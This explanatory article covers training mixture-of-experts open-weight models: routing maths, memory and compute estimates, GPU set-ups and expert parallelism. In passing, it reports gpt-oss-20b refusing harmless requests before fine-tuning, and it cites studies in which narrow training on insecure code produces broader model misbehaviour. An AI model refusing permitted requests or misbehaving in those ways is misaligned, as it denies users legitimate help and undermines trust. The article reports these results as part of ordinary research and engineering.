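# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts open-weight models

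## How a mixture-of-experts model works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, also called a sparse model, is a language model that splits its feed-forward layers into many parallel networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token of text. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, are now sparse. People alter them mainly by fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and by reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own answers. The usual methods for both were developed on dense models, and some need changes before they work on sparse ones.

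A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In a dense model, a bigger feed-forward network means more arithmetic for every token. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026), an engineering guide from Canada's Vector Institute, presents the sparse design as a way to add capacity without using all of it for every token.

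### One token, one layer

Take a token whose vector on reaching an MoE layer is $x$. The layer has $E$ experts, each an ordinary small feed-forward network, and a router, which is a single learned matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{s_j}}$$

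The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities (call this set $T$) and skips the rest. It then rescales the surviving probabilities into gate weights $g_i$, runs the chosen experts on $x$, and adds up their outputs:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and four experts have scores of 1.0, −0.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.13, so only experts 3 and 1 run. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 outputs (2, 0) and expert 1 outputs (1, 4), the layer's output is 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 4), or about (1.73, 1.08).

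Some models skip the rescaling and use $p_i$ directly. In the example, this gives (1.42, 0.88), which has the same direction but is 18% shorter, because 18% of the probability went to experts that didn't run. ElKady and colleagues note that both variants are common, and that the output shrinks more when the router spreads its probability widely.

With top-$k$ selection, a small change in scores can abruptly change which experts are used, and this causes many of the problems discussed later. A dense layer has no comparable jump. If expert 4 in the example instead scored 0.99, just behind expert 1 at 1.00, raising its score to 1.01 would increase its probability by only about a third of a percentage point. But expert 4 would then replace expert 1, and a network with different weights would supply 27% of the output.

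During training, only the experts that processed a token receive a gradient from it, along with the router, which receives one through the gate weights. An expert that the router rarely picks therefore gets little training, so developers add load balancing to spread tokens more evenly across the experts.

### Shared experts, and a new choice at every layer

Many designs add one or more shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their output to the weighted sum above. ElKady and colleagues trace the idea to DeepSeekMoE, an earlier design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They explain that shared experts can hold broadly useful language patterns, which frees the routed experts to handle what is particular to a token and its context. Developers disagree about whether shared experts are worth including. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures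 in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists them as an optional part of the standard 2026 design.

Real layers depart from the textbook formula in other ways too. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes out in full the layer used in Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. K3's router scores 896 experts with a sigmoid, which rates each expert independently, whereas a softmax scores them relative to one another. The router adds a correction to each expert's score and picks the top 16, but it computes the gate weights, which set how much each expert counts, from the uncorrected scores. The routed experts work on a copy of the token's vector compressed from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and the layer expands their combined output afterwards. Two shared experts use the full vector.

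Each MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 7 in layer 10 is unrelated to expert 7 in layer 11. Choosing experts again at each layer makes sense because the token's vector has changed since the previous choice. Attention has mixed in context, and the previous layer's experts have added their output. The same word can therefore go to different experts in different sentences. K3 has 92 MoE layers and selects 16 experts in each, which makes 92 × 16 = 1,472 expert selections for a single token.

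Experts don't seem to divide neatly by subject, with one for code and another for medicine. ElKady and colleagues recorded the routing in Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that handles text, audio and video, on videos from 13 topic areas. For each type of input, they compared the sets of experts used for different topics, scoring the overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.97 over the first 28 layers, so the topic made almost no difference there. Over all 48 layers it was 0.88. If that figure is a plain average across layers, the last 20 layers average about 0.75, which is still a lot of overlap. They also report that the most-used audio experts in the early layers mostly recur in the later ones, but this is hard to interpret because expert numbers in different layers refer to unrelated networks.

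### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all the weights in the model. They must all be stored somewhere throughout training, since any of them may be used for the next token. Active parameters are the weights used to compute one token. They consist of the chosen experts and everything that always runs, such as attention and the shared experts. As a first approximation, the total count determines how much memory the model requires, and the active count determines the amount of computation per token.

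In K3, the routed experts hold nearly all of the stored weights but less than half of the weights used for a given token. Each routed expert consists of three 3,584 × 3,072 matrices, or about 33 million weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so the 896 experts in each of the other 92 layers hold about 2.72 trillion weights in total, roughly 97% of the model's 2.8 trillion. The 16 experts per layer that run for a given token hold only about 49 billion weights across those 92 layers, a little under half of the 104 billion active. Because the other active weights are outside the routed experts, K3's active share of weights (3.7%) is about twice the share of experts chosen (1.8%).

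| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 30.5B | 3.3B | 10.8% | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | 4.4% | 128 | 4 | 0 |
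| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B | 42B | 5.1% | not announced | not announced | not announced |

The first four models, from 2024 and 2025, are no longer the strongest available, but much of the published research on training sparse models uses them. The Muse Spark Open figures come from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which doesn't include expert counts.

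Model names often include both numbers, so "235B-A22B" means 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active. These labels are only a rough guide. The "30B" in the name of the Qwen3-Omni model above covers only the main language component, while the full download holds 35.26 billion parameters. Press figures can also disagree. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave 49 billion active parameters at the preview, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gave 52 billion three weeks later. Anyone sizing a training run should calculate the counts from the model's configuration file.

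### Why researchers end up with sparse models

People usually choose a sparse model because the strongest model they can download happens to be sparse. The clearest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with the same 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. When it launched in October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, then scored higher, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

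The pattern mostly holds for smaller models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists the notable open releases of October, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (552B total parameters, 16B active), Beam 1.0 from the American company Reflection (501B total, 23B active) and a mid-sized Nemotron model from Nvidia (120B total, 12B active).

At around 30 billion parameters, researchers can still avoid the complications of routing by choosing a dense model, though it requires more arithmetic per token. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, has a dense text network of 27.9 billion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its weights take up about as much memory as those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but it uses more than eight times as many of them on each token.

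Sparsity has also been rising. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, activated 8 of 384 experts per layer, and K3 activates 16 of 896 (LMSYS, 2026). The active fraction fell only slightly, from 2.1% to 1.8%, but each layer now has more than twice as many experts to place, balance and keep in training.

### Training the model further

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on pairs of prompts and good responses. Given the prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so the loss is near zero when $p is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls. The training program uses the gradient of this loss to work out how to change each weight to reduce it, makes a small change, and repeats with the next batch. Prompt tokens usually don't count towards the loss.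 In the video task that ElKady and colleagues trained on, only about 350 answer tokens per example counted, though the longest inputs had more than 28,000 tokens. Fine-tuning that updates every weight in the model is called full fine-tuning.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplied by a matrix $W$ now multiplies by $W + BA$. If $W$ is $m \times n$, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor. However long training lasts, $BA$ can shift the layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions, but there are far fewer weights to train. One K3 expert matrix of 3,584 × 3,072 has 11 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (3,584 + 3,072),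 or about 106,000, just under 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. LoRA works with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

**Reinforcement learning** needs a way to score the model's answers, but no example answers. In each step, a program called the sampler uses a copy of the model to generate several responses, or rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. Software tests score code, a checker scores mathematics, and another model scores responses to tasks with no exact answer. A second program, the trainer, uses the rollouts and their scores to compute a gradient that makes the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. For example, if two of eight rollouts for a maths problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common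 scheme, the trainer then pushes the two right answers up with a weight of 0.75 each and the six wrong ones down with a weight of 0.25 each. After the update, the trainer sends the new model weights to the sampler, and the next step begins.

Developers of open models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Mistral spent three extra weeks on it between the preview and release of Large 4, and Stanciuc reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains over K3 to much more computation after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

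The sampler and the trainer are separate programs because the sampler has to generate text quickly, one token at a time, while the trainer processes finished text all at once and has to keep the intermediate results it uses to compute gradients. Each has its own code for the same layers, so the same weights may not give exactly the same numbers in both. Even two programs that only generate text can differ. Li and colleagues compared implementations of the K3 layer in which one multiplies by the gate weight before rounding an expert's intermediate values to low precision, and another multiplies at the end. The two orders are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give slightly different results on a GPU, and in a sparse model a slight difference can change which experts the next router picks.

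## Counting memory and compute before the run

Most of the planning for a training run depends on estimating how much GPU memory and arithmetic it needs. In a sparse model, memory scales with total parameters and arithmetic with active parameters. Besides the weights, memory must hold every expert's gradients and optimizer data throughout training, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software.

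### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Full fine-tuning usually relies on an optimizer called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses the two together to set the size of the next step. Most training also mixes two number formats, with 16 bits for the fast matrix arithmetic and 32 bits for the lasting record of the weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what this costs:

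| What the GPUs hold | Bytes per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| Weights used for computing, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The 32-bit master copy preserves updates that are too small for BF16, the usual 16-bit format. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so if an update should move a weight from 1 to 1.001, a BF16 weight rounds back to 1 and the update is lost. The 32-bit copy keeps the change, and after enough such updates the 16-bit value changes too.

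DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 10.7 TB of memory. The H100, a common training GPU, holds 80 GB, so the run needs at least 135 of them, not counting the memory used to process tokens.

Training can use less memory than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the 16-byte figure, but NVIDIA's software can store Adam's two averages in 16 bits each, reducing the total to 12 bytes. NVIDIA reports a negligible effect on training. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision optimizers, lists a version of Adam that also drops the 32-bit master copy and needs only 8 bytes, including gradients. This version rounds each updated weight up or down at random, with the odds set so that small updates are preserved on average. At 8 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take 5.4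 TB, or 68 GPUs. Dropping the master copy is probably riskier than storing the averages in 16 bits, since the purpose of *M+Adam* is to make low-precision weight updates more stable.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps from the forward pass until it has computed the gradients. Activations can take more memory than anything else, and they depend on the model, batch size and sequence length, so they can't be estimated with a fixed number of bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs comes to 199.5 GB per GPU, of which activations take 131 GB. The other 68.5 GB per GPU adds up to 17.5 TB across the cluster, well above 10.7 TB, because NVIDIA's software keeps gradients in 32 bits and many of the GPUs hold copies of the same attention layers. Activations and this extra memory make the figure of 135 GPUs a loose lower bound.

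Much of the activation memory is avoidable. NVIDIA saves 26.3 GB per GPU, with no extra arithmetic, by multiplying by the gate weight inside each expert, before its last matrix, though this kind of reordering can change the last digits of a layer's output. Discarding selected intermediate results and recomputing them later saves another 42.4 GB and adds less than 5% to the computation. It's still wise to leave a margin. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail for lack of memory with over 30% of it free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

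### What LoRA saves

LoRA removes most of the 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen weight needs no gradient, master copy or running averages, so only the copy used for computing remains. That copy takes 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and about half a byte at 4 bits. The adapters still take around 16 bytes for each of their own parameters, but there are far fewer of them. Activations also still take memory, since the gradient has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach adapters lower down.

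The table gives the memory for each model, with the number of 80 GB GPUs in brackets, rounded up. It excludes adapters and activations.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 8-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.9 TB (24) | 234 GB (3) | 117 GB (2) | 58 GB (1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.8 TB (47) | 470 GB (6) | 235 GB (3) | 118 GB (2) |
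| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB (135) | 1,342 GB (17) | 671 GB (9) | 336 GB (5) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB (560) | 5,600 GB (70) | 2,800 GB (35) | 1,400 GB (18) |

Low precision works for frozen weights because nothing has to update them. The QLoRA method stores the frozen weights on the GPU in 4 bits and converts each block to 16 bits just before multiplying with it. The adapters stay in higher precision. A 4-bit format takes slightly more than half a byte per weight because it also stores scaling factors.

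*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer and reports 1,250 GB for the 16-bit weights, while the table lists 1,342 GB. Both figures are correct, but the paper uses binary gigabytes (GiB) of 2³⁰ bytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes in the table. The difference matters when a model nearly fills a card.

### Operations per token

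In the forward pass, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes one gradient for the weights and another for the layer's inputs. For $N_{\text{active}}$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D$$

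LoRA skips the weight gradients for frozen weights, so its multiplier is closer to 4. Recomputing activations raises the count. Long sequences also raise it, because the formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another in attention.

Measured runs agree with the formula at ordinary sequence lengths. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B*, a page of tested training recipes, reports that full fine-tuning on 2,048-token sequences processes 1,016 tokens per second per GPU. With 5.13 billion active parameters, the formula gives 31 trillion operations per second per GPU, and NVIDIA recorded 33.8 trillion.

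It helps to set each sparse model beside two imaginary dense ones, one with the same total size and one with the same active size:

| Model | Memory, full fine-tuning | Operations per token | Operations per token, dense model of equal total size | Memory, dense model of equal active size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.9 TB | 31 billion | 701 billion (23 times as many) | 82 GB |
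| Qwen3-235B | 3.8 TB | 132 billion | 1,410 billion (11 times) | 352 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB | 222 billion | 4,026 billion (18 times) | 592 GB |

Training DeepSeek-V3 takes as much memory as training a dense 671B model but only about as much arithmetic as training a dense 37B model. The memory is easier to justify when the run has more tokens. Training on trillions of tokens saves a great deal of arithmetic and keeps the GPUs in use for months, whereas training on a few million tokens requires the same memory and saves very little arithmetic.

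Newer models widen this gap. Qwen3-235B uses 9.4% of its parameters for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives a figure of about 4.3% for the later Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The later model needs 69% more memory but 23% less arithmetic per token.

### A small safety fine-tune

Safety researchers often fine-tune on very little data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how narrow bad training leads to broader misbehaviour, trained each adapter on a single GPU with one pass over 4,100 examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on insecure code through Tinker, a managed LoRA training service, and then trained it further on up to about 43,000 examples of good behaviour.

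Suppose a researcher wants to train DeepSeek-V3 on 5,400 examples, and assume they average 500 tokens. That makes 2.7 million tokens, and the arithmetic is

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (2.7 \times 10^6) \approx 6 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations.}$$

An H100's theoretical peak is nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If the run achieves 40% of that, the job takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, on one GPU. NVIDIA's measurements suggest that this estimate is slightly optimistic but the right order of magnitude. Its tuned DeepSeek-V3 set-up, which does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, processes 1,412 tokens per second per H100. At that speed, the job would take 32 GPU-minutes.

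The job needs more than one GPU because the 16-bit weights alone take up 1.3 TB, enough to fill 17 GPUs. The arithmetic would take about a minute and a half if it were split perfectly across those 17, while reading the weights from storage at an assumed 10 GB per second would take over two minutes. A dense 37B model would need the same arithmetic, but its 74 GB of weights would just fit on one GPU.

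Small runs rarely reach 40% of peak throughput. NVIDIA's gpt-oss-120b recipes reach about 3% for full fine-tuning and 9% for LoRA. At 3.4% of peak, the DeepSeek-V3 job would take about 5 GPU-hours, or 17 minutes on 17 GPUs. Small studies therefore need GPUs mainly for the memory to hold the weights, and the training requires little compute by comparison.

Running every random seed and control condition in one session, while the weights are already loaded, saves a lot, whereas halving the dataset saves almost nothing. A managed service can save more by sharing one frozen copy of the model among many customers' adapters. Storing the frozen weights in 8 or 4 bits also reduces memory use, if the training software supports it.

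### When the release is in 4 bits

A model's download size can be a poor guide to the memory needed to train it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with its expert weights in MXFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file is 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB) and the model runs on a single 80 GB GPU. A LoRA run may still need more than one or two of these GPUs.

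Most training tools, however, convert the weights to 16 bits first. The model then takes 234 GB, 3.6 times the size of the download, and no longer fits on two GPUs. Databricks' *Fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model using distributed training* converts the weights through one easy-to-miss setting in its example code. NVIDIA's recipes convert them when they import the model.

One reason for converting was that the MXFP4 code available just after the release could run the model but had no backward pass, so it couldn't compute gradients (Unsloth, 2025). The other was that a 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, so almost every step in fine-tuning is too small to move a weight from one value to the next. This is the BF16 rounding problem in a much worse form. It affects full fine-tuning but not LoRA, which never updates the frozen weights. Unsloth, which makes a fine-tuning library, built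 its own 4-bit method for LoRA and reports that gpt-oss-120b trains in 65 GB with it. That leaves only about 7 GB beyond the 4-bit weights, so the figure is best treated as a minimum for short sequences and small batches.

Rounding a model trained in 16 bits back to MXFP4 restores its small size but can undo some of the training. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), written by an NVIDIA team, measured this loss on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The team fine-tuned it on two tasks: reasoning in languages other than English, and answering harmless requests it used to refuse.

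| gpt-oss-20b | Pass rate, multilingual reasoning | Pass rate, harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As released (MXFP4) | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned in 16 bits | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then quantization-aware training | 100% | 97% |

Quantization-aware training is a second, gentler round of fine-tuning that prepares the weights for rounding. The forward pass uses weights rounded to 4-bit values, so the loss reflects the errors from rounding. The backward pass ignores the rounding, and the optimizer updates a high-precision copy of the weights. By the end, rounding this copy does little harm, and the researcher can export it to MXFP4. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* recommends ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning first, because skipping it gave lower accuracy. The method saves no memory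 during training, since the high-precision weights stay in memory throughout.

For safety work, the drop from 98% to 59% is the most interesting result in the table. The training changed what the model refuses, and plain rounding removed more than half of the gain. A study that measures refusals in the 16-bit model and then publishes a 4-bit version should measure them again in the 4-bit version.

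DeepSeek-V3 has a milder form of the same problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 8-bit training, and DeepSeek released the weights in an 8-bit format too. Converting them to 16 bits doubles their size from about 671 GB to 1,342 GB.

### Documented set-ups for gpt-oss-120b

Several tools publish configurations for this model, which makes it a good check on the arithmetic.

NVIDIA, Databricks and SkyPilot (a tool for running jobs on rented machines) all use one server with eight H100s for LoRA on 16-bit weights. The weights take up 234 GB of the server's 640 GB of GPU memory. Three GPUs would hold them with almost no memory left over, but since GPUs usually come in servers of eight, there is little reason to use so few.

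NVIDIA's recipe for full fine-tuning without offloading uses four such servers. Their 32 GPUs have 2,560 GB of memory in total. The sixteen-byte rule accounts for 1,869 GB of that, which leaves roughly 22 GB per GPU for activations and everything else. With 24 GPUs, the minimum in the earlier table, only about 2 GB per GPU would remain. SkyPilot also uses 32 GPUs, but they are H200s, which have more memory.

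Long sequences raise the requirement further. NVIDIA's recipe for sequences of 32,768 tokens uses 48 H100s, and speed falls from 1,016 tokens per second per GPU to 112. Attention accounts for some of the slowdown, but the rate of useful arithmetic also falls, from 33.8 to about 5 trillion operations per second, so most of it comes from GPUs being idle or doing work that isn't counted as useful.

Full fine-tuning also fits on a single server if some of the training state moves from GPU memory to CPU memory. The method goes back to *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), which moved gradients and optimizer data to the cheaper, more plentiful CPU memory. Adam's averages and the master weights suit this well because the trainer uses them only once per step. The transfers slow training, but on GB200 machines, which have an unusually fast link between CPU and GPU, NVIDIA saved 15 to 20 GB per GPU for DeepSeek-V3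 and lost only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step. Ordinary H100 servers have a slower link, so the slowdown should be larger.

*GPT-OSS*, a guide for the open-source fine-tuning tool Axolotl, gives an offloaded configuration that uses about 49 GiB on each of eight 80 GB GPUs. Each checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume, takes about 720 GB on disk, and the guide recommends having 3 TB free. A 720 GB checkpoint holds about 6 bytes per parameter, which is consistent with storing the weights and Adam's two averages in 16 bits each. If so, this full fine-tuning recipe keeps no 32-bit master copy of the weights and stores fewer bytes per parameter than NVIDIA's.

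| Method | Hardware | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 1 GPU, 65 GB used | Unsloth |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 8 H100s | NVIDIA, Databricks, SkyPilot |
| Full, with offloading | 8 GPUs of 80 GB | Axolotl |
| Full, 2,048-token sequences | 32 H100s | NVIDIA |
| Full | 32 H200s | SkyPilot |
| Full, 32,768-token sequences | 48 H100s | NVIDIA |

On this hardware, the 2.7-million-token job from the DeepSeek-V3 example would take about two minutes with NVIDIA's LoRA recipe, plus loading time. A single rented server is enough for a researcher who needs a large sparse model but not the strongest one.

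### Documented set-ups for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is nearly six times larger and less thoroughly documented. HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* is promotional, but it includes a usable LoRA command for 24 H100s. That number is expected, because the converted weights need 17 GPUs and three full servers have 24. However, the command cuts sequences off at 256 tokens, so a job with 500-token examples would need more memory for activations.

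Training all the weights takes far more memory. *Training DeepSeek 671b*, a page in the documentation of the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, shows how CPU memory can substitute for GPUs. With the optimizer fully offloaded, verl runs DeepSeek-V3 on as few as 96 H20s, which have 96 GB each, and Qwen3-235B on 32. Each eight-GPU server also uses 1.6 TB of CPU memory in this setup. For DeepSeek-V3, verl recommends 128 GPUs when half of the optimizer is offloaded and 256 when none is. An earlier version of the page described a run on 512. These GPU counts also cover the sampler's copy of the model, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't need.

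Sparse models also allow more drastic offloading, in which the experts themselves stay in CPU memory. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* attributes 11.3 billion of the 11.5 billion parameters in a DeepSeek-V3 MoE layer to experts. Across the whole model, everything outside the routed experts comes to about 17 billion parameters, or 34 GB at 16 bits. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA training built on this split. The GPUs handle attention, and the CPU computes the experts where they are stored, so the expert matrices don't have to cross the slow link between CPU and GPU. A dense model offers no such split, because every token would need all of the offloaded weights.

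KVCache-AI measured a total of about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of CPU memory for DeepSeek-V3. The introduction says training can run on two to four RTX 4090s, but these consumer cards normally have 24 GB each, so two can't hold 70 GB. The test machine had two 48 GB versions of the card and a server processor with special matrix instructions. It trained at 40 tokens per second, roughly a thirty-fifth of the speed of one H100 in NVIDIA's tuned cluster. At that rate, the 2.7-million-token job would take about 19 hours, which is slow but workable for a single small study. A study with ten conditions and three seeds each would take more than three weeks, so renting 24 H100s for an afternoon looks more attractive at that scale.

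## Placing the model on many GPUs

Training software has two main ways to divide a sparse model that is too large for one GPU. Parameter sharding gives each GPU a slice of every layer and reassembles the whole layer on every GPU just before running it. Expert parallelism gives each GPU some complete experts and sends tokens to them. Because sharding moves weights and expert parallelism moves tokens, which method transfers less data depends mostly on how many tokens each GPU processes at a time.

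### Sharding moves the weights

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples, and the GPUs average their gradients after each step. The ZeRO method of Rajbhandari and colleagues saves memory by removing this duplication in stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer data among the GPUs, stage 2 splits the gradients too, and stage 3 (ZeRO-3) also splits the weights. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library implements ZeRO. PyTorch, the framework beneath most training software, has an equivalent of ZeRO-3 called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP).

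When eight GPUs train a model with ZeRO-3, each stores an eighth of every layer. Just before layer 1 runs, each GPU sends its eighth to the other seven, so all of them briefly hold the complete layer. Each runs the layer on its own examples, deletes the seven-eighths it received, and moves on to layer 2. The GPUs gather each layer again for the backward pass. Each GPU therefore needs room for its share of the model plus a layer or two. This requires a lot of extra communication, and Hugging Face's guide *DeepSpeed ZeRO* recommends ZeRO-3 only when a model doesn't fit with ZeRO-2.

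In a dense layer, every token uses all of the gathered weights. In an MoE layer, the router has to run before it's clear which experts the tokens need, so the software normally gathers all of them. For DeepSeek-V3, each GPU gathers 22.6 GB of 16-bit expert weights per layer, though each token uses only 8 of the 256 routed experts.

### Expert parallelism moves the tokens

Take DeepSeek-V3 on 64 GPUs in eight servers, with 4,096 tokens on each GPU. Every GPU stores 4 of the 256 experts in each MoE layer, along with its own copy of the router. NVIDIA divides the work of one layer into four stages:

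1. **Route.** Each GPU runs the router on its own tokens and picks eight experts for each.
2. **Dispatch.** Each GPU sorts its token vectors by expert and sends them to the GPUs that hold those experts. Since every GPU may send to every other, this is known as an all-to-all exchange.
3. **Compute.** Each GPU runs its four experts on the tokens that arrived.
4. **Combine.** A second all-to-all exchange returns the outputs to the GPUs the tokens came from, which put them back in order and add them up. The shared expert's output joins the sum here. A GPU can compute it while the other tokens are in transit.

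The backward pass makes the same two journeys in reverse. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so one forward and backward pass involves 232 exchanges.

Expert parallelism avoids moving the experts between GPUs, and it also gives each expert more tokens to process at once. With sharding, each GPU runs all 256 experts on its own 4,096 tokens, or 128 tokens per expert on average. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds four experts, and each expert receives about 8,192 tokens on average from all 64 GPUs. The total arithmetic is the same, but GPUs handle a few large matrix multiplications much more efficiently than many small ones.

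### How much data the tokens carry

A DeepSeek-V3 token vector has 7,168 numbers, which take 14,336 bytes at 16 bits. Sending it to eight experts takes 114,688 bytes, so the traffic is at most about 115 KB per token per layer in each direction. It can be less, because some of the chosen experts may be on the token's own GPU. For $T$ tokens per GPU, $k$ experts per token, vectors of $h$ bytes and $P$ GPUs, NVIDIA's estimate of what each GPU sends in one exchange is

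$$V \approx T \times k \times h \times \frac{P-1}{P}$$

The last factor is the share of experts on other GPUs. It is already 98% with 64 GPUs, so adding more GPUs barely changes the volume. For 4,096 tokens, each GPU sends a little under 470 MB per layer and gets the same amount back. The web page *expert parallelism* gives a total over all 58 layers of 54 GB per GPU in the forward pass and another 54 GB in the backward pass.

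The round trip moves about 0.94 GB per layer, while sharding would move 22.6 GB to gather the experts. The amount sharding moves doesn't depend on the number of tokens, however, so with enough tokens it moves less than the round trip. For DeepSeek-V3, the two are equal at roughly 100,000 tokens per GPU, more than most fine-tuning runs process at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layers and vectors are both much smaller, they are equal at about 18,000. This comparison is rough because it counts bytes but ignores which links they travel over.

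Model developers have found ways to reduce this traffic. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek sends token vectors to the experts in 8 bits, which halves the outgoing traffic, but returns the results in 16 bits for accuracy. Kimi K3 also reduces traffic by compressing vectors before the exchange, as Li and colleagues describe. At 16 bits, K3 sends 16 × 3,584 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token, the same as DeepSeek-V3 would, even though K3 uses twice as many experts per token.

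### Slow links between servers

GPUs in the same server (often called a node) communicate over NVLink, and servers communicate over a slower network, usually InfiniBand. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives practical speeds of about 160 GB/s per GPU over NVLink and 40 GB/s over InfiniBand in DeepSeek's cluster.

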